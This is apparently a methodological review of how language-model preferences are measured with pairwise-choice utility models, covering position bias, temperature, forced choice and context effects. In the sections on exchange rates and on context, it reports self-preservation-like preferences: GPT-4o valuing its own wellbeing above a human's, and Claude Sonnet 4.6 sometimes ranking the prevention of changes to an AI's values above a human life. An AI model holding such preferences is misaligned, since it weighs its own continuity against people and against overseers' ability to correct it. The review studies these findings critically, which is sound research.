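Adding 10 to every utility doesn't change the predictions, because they depend only on the differences between utilities. Multiplying every utility and the noise by the same number doesn't change them either, so researchers have to choose a unit. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which fits Thurstone's formula to comparisons among 500 concepts, sets the standard deviation of every concept's noise to 1.

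For one-token choices, temperature is part of this scale. Doubling T halves the log odds, so a researcher who always sets the noise scale to 1 will get utilities half as far apart:

| | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tea over coffee | 70% | 60% |
| Coffee over water | 80% | 67% |
| Tea over water | 90% | 75% |
| Estimated utility of tea | 2.23 | 1.12 |
| Estimated utility of coffee | 1.39 | 0.69 |
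| Estimated utility of water | 0 | 0 |

The ranking and the ratios of differences are the same at both temperatures. In both columns, the gap between tea and coffee is 61% of the gap between coffee and water. For answers of several tokens, even the ranking may change with temperature, as in the earlier two-opening example.

This means that the sizes of estimated differences can't be compared directly between models. Suppose one language model picks tea over coffee 70% of the time and another picks it 84% of the time. The estimated differences are 0.85 and 1.66, but the second model's preference for tea is not necessarily twice as strong. The providers' temperatures may differ, or training might have scaled up all of the second model's logit differences, including those between options it treats as nearly equivalent. The same problem arises when a researcher compares one model before and after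 extra training, or with reasoning on and off.

Measuring both models' preferences in money can help to compare them. If the second model's logits are all twice as far apart, so are its logits for different amounts of money. A researcher could find how large a discount on coffee would make each model indifferent between the drinks. If the discount is 50 cents for both, they value tea over coffee by the same amount of money, even though one chooses tea more consistently.

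If the choices are unanimous, such as tea winning 20 times out of 20, the estimated log odds are infinite. We can infer that the probability of tea is probably above about 86%, but we can't put an upper limit on it. Fitting software still returns a finite number, which may depend mostly on its penalty for large utilities or on when it stops searching.

Other comparisons can sometimes supply the missing information. If tea always beats water, but tea sometimes loses to coffee and coffee sometimes loses to water, the utility gaps between tea and coffee and between coffee and water both have finite estimates. Their sum gives a finite estimate of the gap between tea and water. But if an option wins every comparison, its estimated utility has no upper limit. At T = 0 nearly every comparison is unanimous, so the results can rank the options but give almost no information about the distances between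 them.

### Utility Engineering

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied Thurstone's formula to language models on a much larger scale. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "A selection of AIs are granted citizenship in Japan", and had 18 open-source and five proprietary models choose between two at a time. They presented the two outcomes as observations about the state of the world, asked which implied state the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply.

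For most experiments, the researchers sent each prompt ten times at T = 1, then ten more times with the options swapped, and pooled the 20 replies into one frequency. A model that always answers "A" therefore gets a 50/50 split, which they interpret as indifference.

Asking about every pair would have taken about 2.5 million replies per model. By default, Mazeika and colleagues sampled 2N log₂(N) pairs for N outcomes, or about 9,000 pairs (7% of the total) for 500 outcomes. They began with random pairs and fitted a mean and a variance for each outcome. They then favoured new pairs whose fitted means were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons, and refitted after each batch. Pairs with close means are useful because their replies are less likely to be unanimous.

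They tested whether the choices were coherent in several ways:

| Test | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness | Average share of the more popular option in each pair | 90.3% for GPT-4o |
| Transitivity | How often three outcomes form a cycle | Under 1% for the largest models |
| Prediction | Share of held-out pairs where the fitted utilities pick the more popular option | 92.0% for GPT-4o |
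| Gambles | Whether the utility of a gamble matches the average utility of its possible results | Smaller errors in more capable models |
| Open questions | How often a free-text answer names the option with the highest utility | Over 60% for the largest models |

As a baseline, a random chooser scored 58.7% on decisiveness. That is about what 20 coin flips would give, because one side usually comes up slightly more often than the other. The random chooser's fitted utilities predicted 50.3% of held-out pairs. Coin flips would also make about a quarter of triples cyclic. GPT-4o's choices are clearly more orderly than chance would produce.

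The prediction score measures only whether the fitted utilities put the right option ahead. If a model picks an outcome 95% of the time and the utilities predict 55%, the pair still counts as a success. The 92% score is therefore good evidence that the ranking is stable, but weak evidence of how far apart the utilities are.

The gambles are a stronger test of distance. One example offered a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. For the gamble's utility to match the average utility of its two outcomes, a model must do more than rank the options in the right order. The match was closer in models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Mazeika and colleagues also trained simple linear predictors on the models' internal activations. These predicted choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did in the larger models, but little better than chance in small ones.

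#### Exchange rates between lives

The most widely discussed results concern how GPT-4o trades lives of different groups against each other. Mazeika and colleagues measured the utility of outcomes involving N people from a group X, and fitted a curve to each group:

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

Here a_X is how much the utility rises with the number of people, and b_X is the group's starting level. The exchange rate between two groups is the ratio of the numbers of people at which their utilities are equal. If both groups have the same a, the rate is exp((b_X − b_Y) / a).

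In the utilities this method produced for GPT-4o, one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives, and one atheist life was worth roughly ten Christian lives. Lives in the United States ranked below lives in China, which ranked below lives in Pakistan. GPT-4o's own wellbeing ranked above that of a middle-class American. Arctotherium later applied a similar method to further models in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*.

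An exchange rate avoids the scale problem because halving the temperature of a one-token choice doubles both a and b, leaving their ratio unchanged. But the formula magnifies small differences. With a = 1, a gap of 2.3 between the groups gives a rate of 10 to 1. With a = 0.5 and the same gap, the rate is 100 to 1, although the model's preference between equal numbers of people has not changed. A model whose choices depend little on the numbers of people will therefore have extreme exchange rates even if it only modestly favors one group. The formula also magnifies errors in a. If the true a is 1 and the estimate is 0.8, a rate of 10 becomes 18.

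An exchange rate of 10 to 1 comes from a curve fitted to utilities, which were themselves fitted to one-letter answers, so it is not direct evidence that GPT-4o would let ten Americans die to save one Japanese person. At least for this prompt, the order of the groups is better supported than the size of the rates.

#### The temperature check

In an appendix, Mazeika and colleagues repeated the fit at different temperatures and with different numbers of samples per prompt, for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The fitted means correlated above 0.99 across temperatures. GPT-4o's means moved more when the number of samples changed.

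The high correlation is expected given the scale problem, because multiplying every utility by the same positive factor doesn't change the correlation. If doubling T halved every utility, the correlation would still be exactly 1. The check therefore shows that the order and relative spacing of the outcomes are stable, but not that a model expresses equally strong preferences at every temperature. Sampling noise does lower the correlation, because it shifts each outcome's utility separately. For anyone repeating this kind of study, extra samples are probably a better use of the budget than extra temperatures.

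### What a good fit does not show

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense", that they become more coherent as models grow, and that developers should learn to inspect and change them. As a demonstration, they trained Llama-3.1-8B to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the majority from 73.2% to 90.6% on new questions. Other researchers have adopted the same measurement method. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), for example, uses it to measure models' views on teaching.

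The evidence for orderly choices is good, but orderly choices do not require values. A program that always picks the option with more words would be perfectly decisive and transitive, and utilities fitted to its choices would predict its choices on new pairs, but those utilities would only measure length. GPT-4o is clearly not doing that, since it responds sensibly to amounts of money, but the example shows that a good fit alone is little evidence of where a ranking comes from.

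#### Stronger and weaker versions of the same outcome

If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?* with 100 statements from the *Utility Engineering* set. They used seven versions of each statement, ordered from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 other statements. The win rate against a given statement should never fall from one version to the next.

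On average across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of these seven-step curves never fell. When the models compared two versions directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time, but this ranking did not carry over reliably to comparisons with anything else. In all three sizes of GPT-5.4, turning reasoning on raised the share of curves that never fell, from 25.3% to 58.2% in the smallest. Size had no consistent effect. With reasoning off, the share was 54.1% for the medium model and 41.3% for the largest.

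The 59.5% probably makes the models look less coherent than they are. One small dip anywhere in a curve counts as a failure, yet the best-fitting curve without dips explained 93% of the variation on average. The study also sampled at temperature 0, with ten replies in each order. If the ten replies in each order are identical, a win rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a tiny change in the logits near a tie can lower the measured win rate by 50 points.

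The same measure can also score a model too high, because a flat curve passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on had the highest score, 80.1%, though its average win rate barely rose from the worst version to the best. At the low end, the base version of GLM-4.5 scored 10.1%. Ajayi and colleagues read its token probabilities instead of counting replies, so even a tiny dip counted against it.

The result still matters for *Utility Engineering*. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a simple model of how choices depend on the version and the comparison statement. It predicted held-out choices well, scoring 91.8%, compared with 66.4% when the version labels were scrambled. High predictive accuracy and frequent local reversals can occur in the same model, in which case a fitted utility summarizes the general trend usefully but is a poor guide to any particular close call.

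#### Offering a model what it prefers

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked whether fitted utilities predict anything besides further choices. They fitted Thurstone's formula to seven models' choices in four areas: religions, animal species, countries and policies. The utilities correctly predicted the choice in 94.4% of held-out pairs on average, slightly better than for GPT-4o in the original study.

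The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and translated Chinese into English. The prompt described a competition and said that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The model had ranked this outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Three AI judges compared the two texts without seeing the promised outcomes.

| Change to the prompt | How often judges preferred the resulting text |
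|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome instead of low-ranked | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do well | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is indistinguishable from chance, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The other rows rule out the simplest explanations for this null result. They show that the models could write better when urged to, that the judges could tell the difference, and that the promised outcome did affect the writing when it was harmful.

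This is strong evidence against treating the utilities as goals that a model works towards, but weaker evidence against treating them as predictors of choice. A model asked to select a charity might still follow its fitted ranking, even if the prospect of funding that charity does not improve its essays. The free-text answers in *Utility Engineering* also suggest that the utilities predict choices, but they too come from asking the model to choose. Whether the utilities predict behaviour has to be tested for each kind of behaviour.

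### Measuring attitudes to risk

Buchanan and Foster gave up breadth for a much tighter model. Instead of fitting a separate utility to each of 500 outcomes, they assumed that a single formula determines the utility of any investment:

V = μ − βR

Here μ is the expected return in percent. R is μ² + σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the return, so R grows with risk. The model is risk-averse if β is positive, and its choices depend only on the expected return if β is 0.

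The formula for choices is then Luce's, with one extra number:

log(P(A) / P(B)) = κ(V_A − V_B) / T

κ measures how many logit points one unit of utility is worth. If T is unknown, choices cannot separate κ from T. β does not have this problem, because it comes from dividing the effect of risk on the log odds by the effect of return, and the scale cancels. In effect, Buchanan and Foster use expected return as the yardstick.

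The study tested 12 models without reasoning in June 2026. Each prompt offered two portfolios and asked for one letter. For seven open-weight models, the study read the logits directly. For five commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, it drew 20 samples per prompt at T = 1 without truncation. It presented each pair in both orders, and for the open-weight models it averaged the log odds to cancel any constant advantage of the first position.

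All 12 estimates of β were positive, from about 0.003 to 0.011. To see what they mean, take a safe portfolio with an expected return of 4% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a risky one with 12% and 35%. The difference in R is 1,253, so a model with β below 8/1,253 = 0.0064 leans towards the risky portfolio. Setting aside position effects, the estimates for five of the models imply these choices:

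| Model | β | κ | Utility of risky minus safe | Chooses risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 1.48 | 2.4 | 97% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.63 | 3.9 | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.04 | −3.4 | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.25 | −1.9 | 39% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.10 | −6.2 | 35% |

Measured in units of return, Qwen has a stronger preference for the risky portfolio than Gemma 4 does, and Llama has a stronger preference against it than Gemma 2 does. Choice frequencies alone would suggest the opposite, because the logits of Gemma 4 and Gemma 2 respond more strongly to any difference in utility, which makes their choices more consistent.

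#### The same question in three formats

Buchanan and Foster repeated the test on the open-weight models with a compact, table-like prompt and with a version that replaced words such as "choose" with "select". The portfolios were the same. The table gives β multiplied by 1,000:

| Model | Original | Compact | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.3 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
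| Gemma 4 31B | 4.5 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.9 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1 | 0.2 | 5.8 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 11.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

Every estimate stayed positive, so the finding that these models are risk-averse holds, but their ranking changes with the prompt. The most risk-averse model is Ministral with the original prompt, Gemma 2 with the compact one and Llama 3.1 8B with the reworded one. For Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 8B, β looks like a fairly stable property of the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, β fell by a factor of 60 between two ways of laying out the same numbers, a change more than 20 times its standard error.

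That drop changes behaviour less than its size suggests. In the example above, it would move Llama's share for the risky portfolio only from 47% to 54%, because the model's logits depend only weakly on the portfolios in either format. Dividing one weak effect by another produces an unstable ratio, so an estimate of β should appear alongside the estimate of κ.

#### How well the formula fits

With the original prompt, the formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' logit gaps on the pairs of portfolios that Buchanan and Foster had picked. Those pairs were unusually favourable to the formula because the portfolios differed widely in return and risk. On randomly drawn pairs, the formula explained only 48% to 71%.

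β barely changed between the two sets of pairs, which is reassuring. But κ was 7% to 47% higher on the random pairs, when a correct formula would give the same value for both. The likely reason is that the logits level off: an extra point of utility adds less to the log odds when one portfolio is already far ahead. If so, a single straight-line scale understates differences between close options and overstates those between distant ones.

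The models also passed some basic tests of rationality. All 12 favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk every time. Eleven ranked the options consistently in at least 95% of the triples that tested this, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so in 86%.

The models did much worse on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a property that Luce's formula requires. Under this property, adding a third option should not change the odds between the first two. Buchanan and Foster added a portfolio that was worse than both others in return and in risk, and scored the change in odds on an index where 1 means no change. Scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B, equivalent to a shift of about 17% in the odds, to 0.12 for Gemma 4, a 15-fold shift. The softmax guarantees this independence within one prompt, but adding an option makes a new prompt, for which the network computes new logits. Utilities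 fitted to pairs may therefore predict choices among more than two options badly, even for Gemma 4, which fits the formula best on pairs.

Buchanan and Foster also tested their method on models whose preferences they had set. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to follow the formula, with β = 0.0001 in one and 0.0045 in the other, and then estimated β from new portfolios. The estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. They report that both targets fall inside the 95% confidence intervals, but the paper's standard errors are too small for that to be true. Still, the differences are tiny in practical terms, and the method can clearly detect a preference when a model has one. Detection was easier here than with the original Llama, though, because training had also raised κ from 0.04 to 1.0 in one copy and 0.7 in the other.

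## Effects of option order, forced choice, wording and context

Suppose four models each choose between A and B 200 times, 100 times with A first in the prompt and 100 times with B first.

| Model | Chooses A when A comes first | Chooses A when B comes first | Overall share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first option | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| Splits evenly | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 50% |
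| Leans towards A and towards the first option | 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 70% |
| Leans towards A only | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 70% |

The first two models both choose A half the time, but the first responds only to position. The last two also differ, though both choose A 70% of the time. A study should therefore report the count for each order as well as the average. Mazeika and colleagues used both orders in *Utility Engineering* but pooled the replies, which would make a model like the first look indifferent.

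The two counts also give an estimate of the position effect. If coming first adds a constant b to an option's log odds, then

log odds of A when A comes first = u + b

log odds of A when B comes first = u − b

where u is the model's leaning towards A with no position effect. The average of the two log odds gives u, and half their difference gives b. For the third model, the log odds are 2.20 and 0, so u and b are both 1.10. Its leaning towards A is then 75%, not 70%.

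Averaging the shares from the two orders pulls the result towards 50%, and a stronger position bias pulls it further. With u = 0.85, which corresponds to choosing A 70% of the time without position bias, and b = 3, a model chooses A 98% of the time when A comes first and 10% when B does, an average of 54%. Using both orders stops position from deciding which option wins overall, but the average understates how strongly the model favours the winner.

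Studies with many pairs of options often sort the pairs by whether order changes the answer. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) calls a pair order-stable if the same option wins in both orders and order-sensitive if not, and reports the two groups separately. It counts each pair as one observation, because counting the two orders separately would double the apparent sample size. With random sampling, though, one reply per order isn't enough to classify a pair. If a model picks A 70% of the time in either order, it has no position bias, but its two replies will still differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

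### The size and direction of position effects

In 2025, Laurito and colleagues reported that language models prefer text written by language models, which they called "AI–AI bias". Five models chose between a human's and a model's description of the same product, research paper or film, and saw the two descriptions in both orders. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the 21,828 valid choices. In the 27 runs with records of how often the choosing model took whichever text came first, the rate ranged from 10.9%, for GPT-3.5 judging GPT-4's film summaries, to 92.3%, for Llama 3.1 70B judging Mixtral's product descriptions.

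Żatuchin also counted the items for which the model chose the text in the same position both times, so that the order decided the result. The share ranged from 8% to 84% of items, with a median of 40%. The median is limited evidence of an order effect because each order usually got only one reply. If the models sampled their answers at random, a steady 70/30 preference for one text would produce about the same figure. But chance can't explain rates of choosing the first text as far apart as 10.9% and 92.3%. In 18 of the 27 runs, the model-written text also won significantly more or less often when it came first, and chance alone would produce only one or two such runs.

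The original finding still holds, because choosing by position pulls shares towards 50% when both orders are averaged, so it can't create an overall preference. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time. Comparisons between models are less reliable. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions over the human ones 63% of the time, well below its average for other models' descriptions. This gap is weak evidence of a preference against its own writing, because it decided 72% of those items by position, compared with 26% of the others. Among the items where it chose the same text in both orders, it favoured its own descriptions over the human ones slightly more often than it favoured other models' descriptions.

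A researcher might hope to measure a model's position bias once and subtract it from later results. The direction of the bias changes too easily for that. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models compare summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. The models had to name a winner, and each saw 1,200 pairs in both orders. In one layout the article came before the two summaries, and in the other it came after them. The table gives the share of pairs for which each model took the same position both times:

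| Judge | Article before: took first twice | Article before: took second twice | Article after: took first twice | Article after: took second twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52% | 1% | 7% | 26% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15% | 12% | 8% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 17% | 10% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19% | 6% | 11% | 12% |

In seven of the eight cases, the model favoured the summary next to the article. Given the same summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 would look strongly biased towards the first option in one study and towards the second in another.

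Position bias depends on the question as well as the layout. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), Jev, the model that returns a probability for each option, leaned towards the second option in one study and had almost no average lean in another. Its maker, TypeSafe, reports a lean towards the first option. Methods such as the one in *SCOPE* (Jeong, Kim and Whangbo, 2025) estimate a model's position bias from prompts without any content and then place the correct answers to offset it, but that estimate may not apply to a question about, say, honesty and kindness. Reversing the order of the actual options avoids the assumption that it does.

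### Why more samples do not remove the bias

Every reply to a prompt that lists A first includes the same advantage for A. A thousand replies give a more precise estimate of u + b than ten do, but they can't separate u from b. Changing the temperature doesn't separate them either, because for a one-token answer it divides the whole sum by T. With u = 0.5 and b = 1, the share of A is:

| | T = 0.2 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
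|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 99.9% | 82% | 68% |
| B first | 8% | 38% | 44% |
| Average | 54% | 60% | 56% |

Without the bias, this model would choose A 62% of the time at T = 1. With greedy decoding, it always picks the first option because b is larger than u, so it chooses A exactly 50% of the time when averaged over both orders.

Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, compared repetition with reordering directly. They gave 20 models 1,700 exam questions. Each model answered every question eight times with the options in their original order, and eight times with the options in the original order, the reverse and six random orders. The table shows how many of the questions a model answered correctly at first it later got wrong at least once:

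| Model | Same order eight times | Eight presentations with reordering |
|---|---|---|
| AutoTrust-JEV-27B-v1.1 | 0% | 23% |
| All 12 open imitations of Jev | 0% to 1% | 23% to 64% |
| Jev 1.13 | 9% | 27% |
| Jev 1.14 | 9% | 28% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 32% | 36% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 42% | 48% |

AutoTrust-JEV-27B-v1.1 gave the same answer to every question on all eight repeats, so repeating the questions without reordering the options would have made the model look perfectly stable. For Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GLM-5.3-Flash, most of the variation appeared even with the options in a fixed order, and reordering them added little. These two models reasoned before answering, though only at a low effort setting. The seriousness of the order effect therefore varies between current models, and a researcher needs to repeat questions both with and without reordering the options to measure it.

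When the researchers reversed the order of the options, Jev 1.14 changed its answer on 409 questions. It lost 113 correct answers, gained 120 and switched from one wrong answer to another on the other 176. Because the net gain was only seven correct answers, these changes would have been hard to detect from average accuracy. The test questions had correct answers, unlike preference questions. But Jev changed its answers more often on hard questions than on easy ones, so a close choice between two acceptable options could be at least as sensitive to order.

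Option order can change the winner in individual pairs and yet may barely affect the overall ranking. In *JEV versus LLMs*, Jev picked the same winner in 98.6% of repeated requests. Swapping the options changed the winner in 8.5% of pairs in one study and 8.8% in another, but the scores from the two orders had a correlation of 0.98. Reversals can cancel out when each item's score comes from many comparisons.

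#### The DeepSeek resampling check

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, asked models which of two simulated patients should have priority. To measure how much the choice depended on details that track group membership, they also made two altered versions of each pair, changing only those details for one patient. When each pair was shown in both orders, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave different answers for 18% of the original pairs in one condition and 22% in the other. For one of the altered versions, the rate was 43% to 44%.

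Wu and Xiao also sampled this model 20 times per prompt at T = 1, whereas the rates above appear to come from single replies at temperature 0. Each condition had 99 pairs, and its 7,920 sampled replies are exactly enough for two altered versions of each pair in two orders, with none left for the original pairs. The check therefore doesn't measure how much order inconsistency remained after resampling. In one condition, resampling did change the estimated effect of the altered details, from 22.7 percentage points with single replies to 16.7 with sampled probabilities. Part of that change may come from the temperature rather than the number of replies. Sampling a prompt 20 times gives a more precise probability, but the options are in the same order each time.

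#### Spending the same budget on different orders

Varying the order of the options doesn't have to take more requests than repeating one order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) had models score texts on a five-point scale, with ten requests per item. It compared repeating one order of the scale ten times with using ten orders that placed each score equally often in each position. The balanced orders produced a significantly higher correlation with human scores in 8 of 12 comparisons and were never significantly worse. A balanced set of ten also takes far fewer requests than trying all 120 possible orders of five options.

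If the first option is always labeled A, a bias toward the letter A can't be distinguished from a bias toward the first position. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes a design that uses both orders equally often and labels the options with randomly chosen letters, so that a bias toward one letter doesn't consistently favor either position.

### Forced choices and neutral answers

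A prompt that accepts only "A" or "B" can produce split answers across repeated samples even if option order has no effect. The model may treat the options as equal, or its choice may depend on details that the prompt leaves out.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) measured the "stated preferences" of 24 models by asking them to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, two at a time. When the models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", they gave one of these neutral replies 48.2% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. A forced choice would have recorded a preference for one of the two values in all of these cases.

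Neutral replies leave fewer comparisons for ranking a model's values. Sixteen values form 120 pairs. If a researcher asks about each pair once and 48% of replies are neutral, about 62 pairs have a winner. If 90% are neutral, only 12 do, which is too few because linking all 16 values takes at least 15 comparisons. With forced choices, the ranking always looks complete, but it doesn't show which answers reflect a strong preference and which the model gave only because it had to choose.

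Mahajan and colleagues then compared the rankings with revealed preferences, which they inferred from the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

| Stated preferences | Choices in dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely, about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B |
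| Neutral replies allowed | Forced | Generally higher, about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Neutral replies allowed | Neutral replies allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The improvement in the second row suggests that many of the forced stated answers were weak or arbitrary, and that leaving them out made the rest more informative. Neutral replies to the dilemmas were so common that they left few decisive choices to base the rankings on, so the third row doesn't show that models abandon their values in practice.

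#### The case for forcing a choice

The third row also supports forced choice, since allowing neutral answers can leave almost no preferences to measure. An agent that has to book one hotel or send one draft can't answer "it depends". A forced choice in a realistic task may predict what it will do better than a neutral answer to an abstract question.

A neutral answer can also hide a leaning. A model might answer "equal" to any sensitive comparison and still choose one side 80% of the time when forced to. Sampling forced replies at T = 1 would show how strong the leaning is, but Mahajan and colleagues used deterministic decoding. Even with sampling, an 80% share under forced choice is evidence only about what the model does when it can't give a neutral answer.

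In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) revisited the exchange rates in *Utility Engineering* by asking GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries at T = 1. The model favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but chose "No preference" for every pair of countries on a five-point scale that included that option.

Khan and colleagues correctly conclude that the original result depends on how the question is asked, but that doesn't make the neutral answer the true one. If the forced ranking were only noise, it should disappear with enough samples, yet GPT-4o favoured some countries under forced choice in both studies. The cautious reading is that GPT-4o declines to rank lives if the prompt allows a neutral answer, but favours some countries when forced to choose. Calling that leaning "GPT-4o's value for human lives" leaves out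 the more common-sense neutral answer.

#### Adding a neutral option also changes the other answers

A neutral option can alter the choices of a model that rarely uses it. When Zarei and colleagues added "Equal" to their prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 hardly ever chose it in the layout that put the article first, yet the share of pairs on which its verdict changed when the options were swapped rose from 53% to 70%. Such changes became more common in six of the eight combinations of four judges and two layouts. Some of the increase came from judges that answered "Equal" in one order and picked a winner in the other.

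Zarei and colleagues got better results when the judges assessed one criterion at a time and wrote an analysis before choosing. Adding both the analysis and the "Equal" option to this procedure cut disagreement by 44% to 65%. But the judges then picked the same winner in both orders for only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and called 51% to 67% equal both times. Reporting only the lower disagreement would hide how rarely the judges had a consistent favourite.

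It is safest to use both forced choice and a format that allows neutral replies, and to present the options in both orders in each format. The results should report the share of neutral replies separately, along with the share of pairs in which the same option wins in both orders.

### Wording and reply length

Changes that barely affect a question's meaning can also change the answers. Khan and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They listed the answers from most to least important or in reverse, and asked for either a number or the answer's full text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answer often moved by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. A researcher could therefore mistake the effect of a format change for a difference between national cultures.

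Khan and colleagues also tested preferences indirectly, by having models compare job applicants' cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results on three of six cultural dimensions, and so did changing the model's role between hiring manager, job applicant and career coach. An applicant and a manager can reasonably look for different things, so the effect of changing roles is easier to justify than the effect of reversing the answer scale.

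Reply length can matter too. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) studied ten small models from five families. In the short format, a model chose between two actions in an everyday dilemma, and the researchers inferred which values it favoured from the values behind each action. In the long format, it wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those that expressed its most preferred values. The researchers treated a value as more important if it appeared earlier.

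The values inferred from short replies correlated only weakly with those inferred from long replies. Replies with 5 arguments also agreed poorly with longer ones, while replies with 10 and 20 arguments agreed better. Some of the mismatch may come from the measures rather than the models, because choosing an action and placing an argument early are different behaviours, and another model, GPT-4o, decided which of 301 values each argument expressed. The result is still a good reason not to assume that one-letter choices predict how a model will weigh values in an essay.

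Nair and Wang also drew ten long replies to each prompt at a temperature of 0.9. Models with post-training ranked values more consistently across these replies than models without it. But a model that ranks values consistently across samples in one format may still rank them differently in another.

### The task around the question

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) put the same choices inside different tasks. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.3-70B, chose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video-blog script. A neutral version gave only the question. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens before answering.

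In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on questions such as which has "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. Each model answered every question 20 times in each order and context, for 126,000 replies in total. The researchers kept only the choices that were the same in both orders, roughly 80% of them. For each pair of countries, they compared how often one beat the other in two contexts, then combined the evidence from all 105 pairs with a Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test.

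They repeated the test on Llama-3.3-70B with reworded prompts and with temperatures from 0 to 1:

| What changed | Significant results for Llama-3.3-70B | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The task | 22 of 60 | 37% |
| The wording | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| The temperature | 8 of 150 | 5% |

About 5% of such tests would be significant by chance, so the temperature result is what we would expect if temperature had no effect. The three significant results out of 30 for wording could easily be chance too, but the effect of the task is much too large for chance to explain.

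Choice frequencies may have changed with temperature despite this result, because the test mainly detects changes that favour the same side across many pairs. Opposite shifts can cancel out, as they can in GYROval's average scores. Reasoning before the answer may also have weakened the effect of temperature.

#### Utilities in five contexts

In the second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues fitted Thurstone's formula to choices among 50 outcomes, with ten replies per pair in each order and context. The broad ranking hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. Saving lives, for example, tends to rank above receiving money whatever the context. But 61% of outcomes ranked significantly differently between at least two contexts.

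Changing the context could affect conclusions about safety. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a school essay, preventing a change to an AI's values ranked above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions. This happened in two regions when the model wrote a video-blog script, and in none in the other three contexts. A study that used only the school essay would have made the model look much more alarming than one that used the neutral prompt.

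Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates, here the ratio of two outcomes' utilities with "no change" set at zero. For the median pair, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. This probably overstates the effect of context, because the largest of five noisy estimates would exceed the smallest even if context had no effect. Two contexts typically differed by a factor of 1.55. Ratios also become unstable when the utility in the denominator is close to zero.

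Whether these shifts count as evidence against a preference depends on what the model is choosing. A person might call a different country "cooler" in a light-hearted video script than in a newspaper, because the audiences differ. A model may likewise be choosing what suits the text or what it predicts the user wants. Trhlik and colleagues did not separate these explanations from a change in the model's own preferences. Either way, the neutral prompt is also a context, so it doesn't show what the model would choose without one. The neutral replies leaned more towards countries of the Global North than each model's average, and the video-blog replies leaned more towards the Global South.

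### Variation within a prompt and between prompts

Suppose three models each answer ten wordings of the same question, and every one of them chooses A in 70% of all replies.

| Model | Share of A for each wording | Variance within prompts | Variance between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% on all ten | 0.21 | 0 |
| Second | 90% on five, 50% on five | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Third | 100% on seven, 0% on three | 0 | 0.21 |

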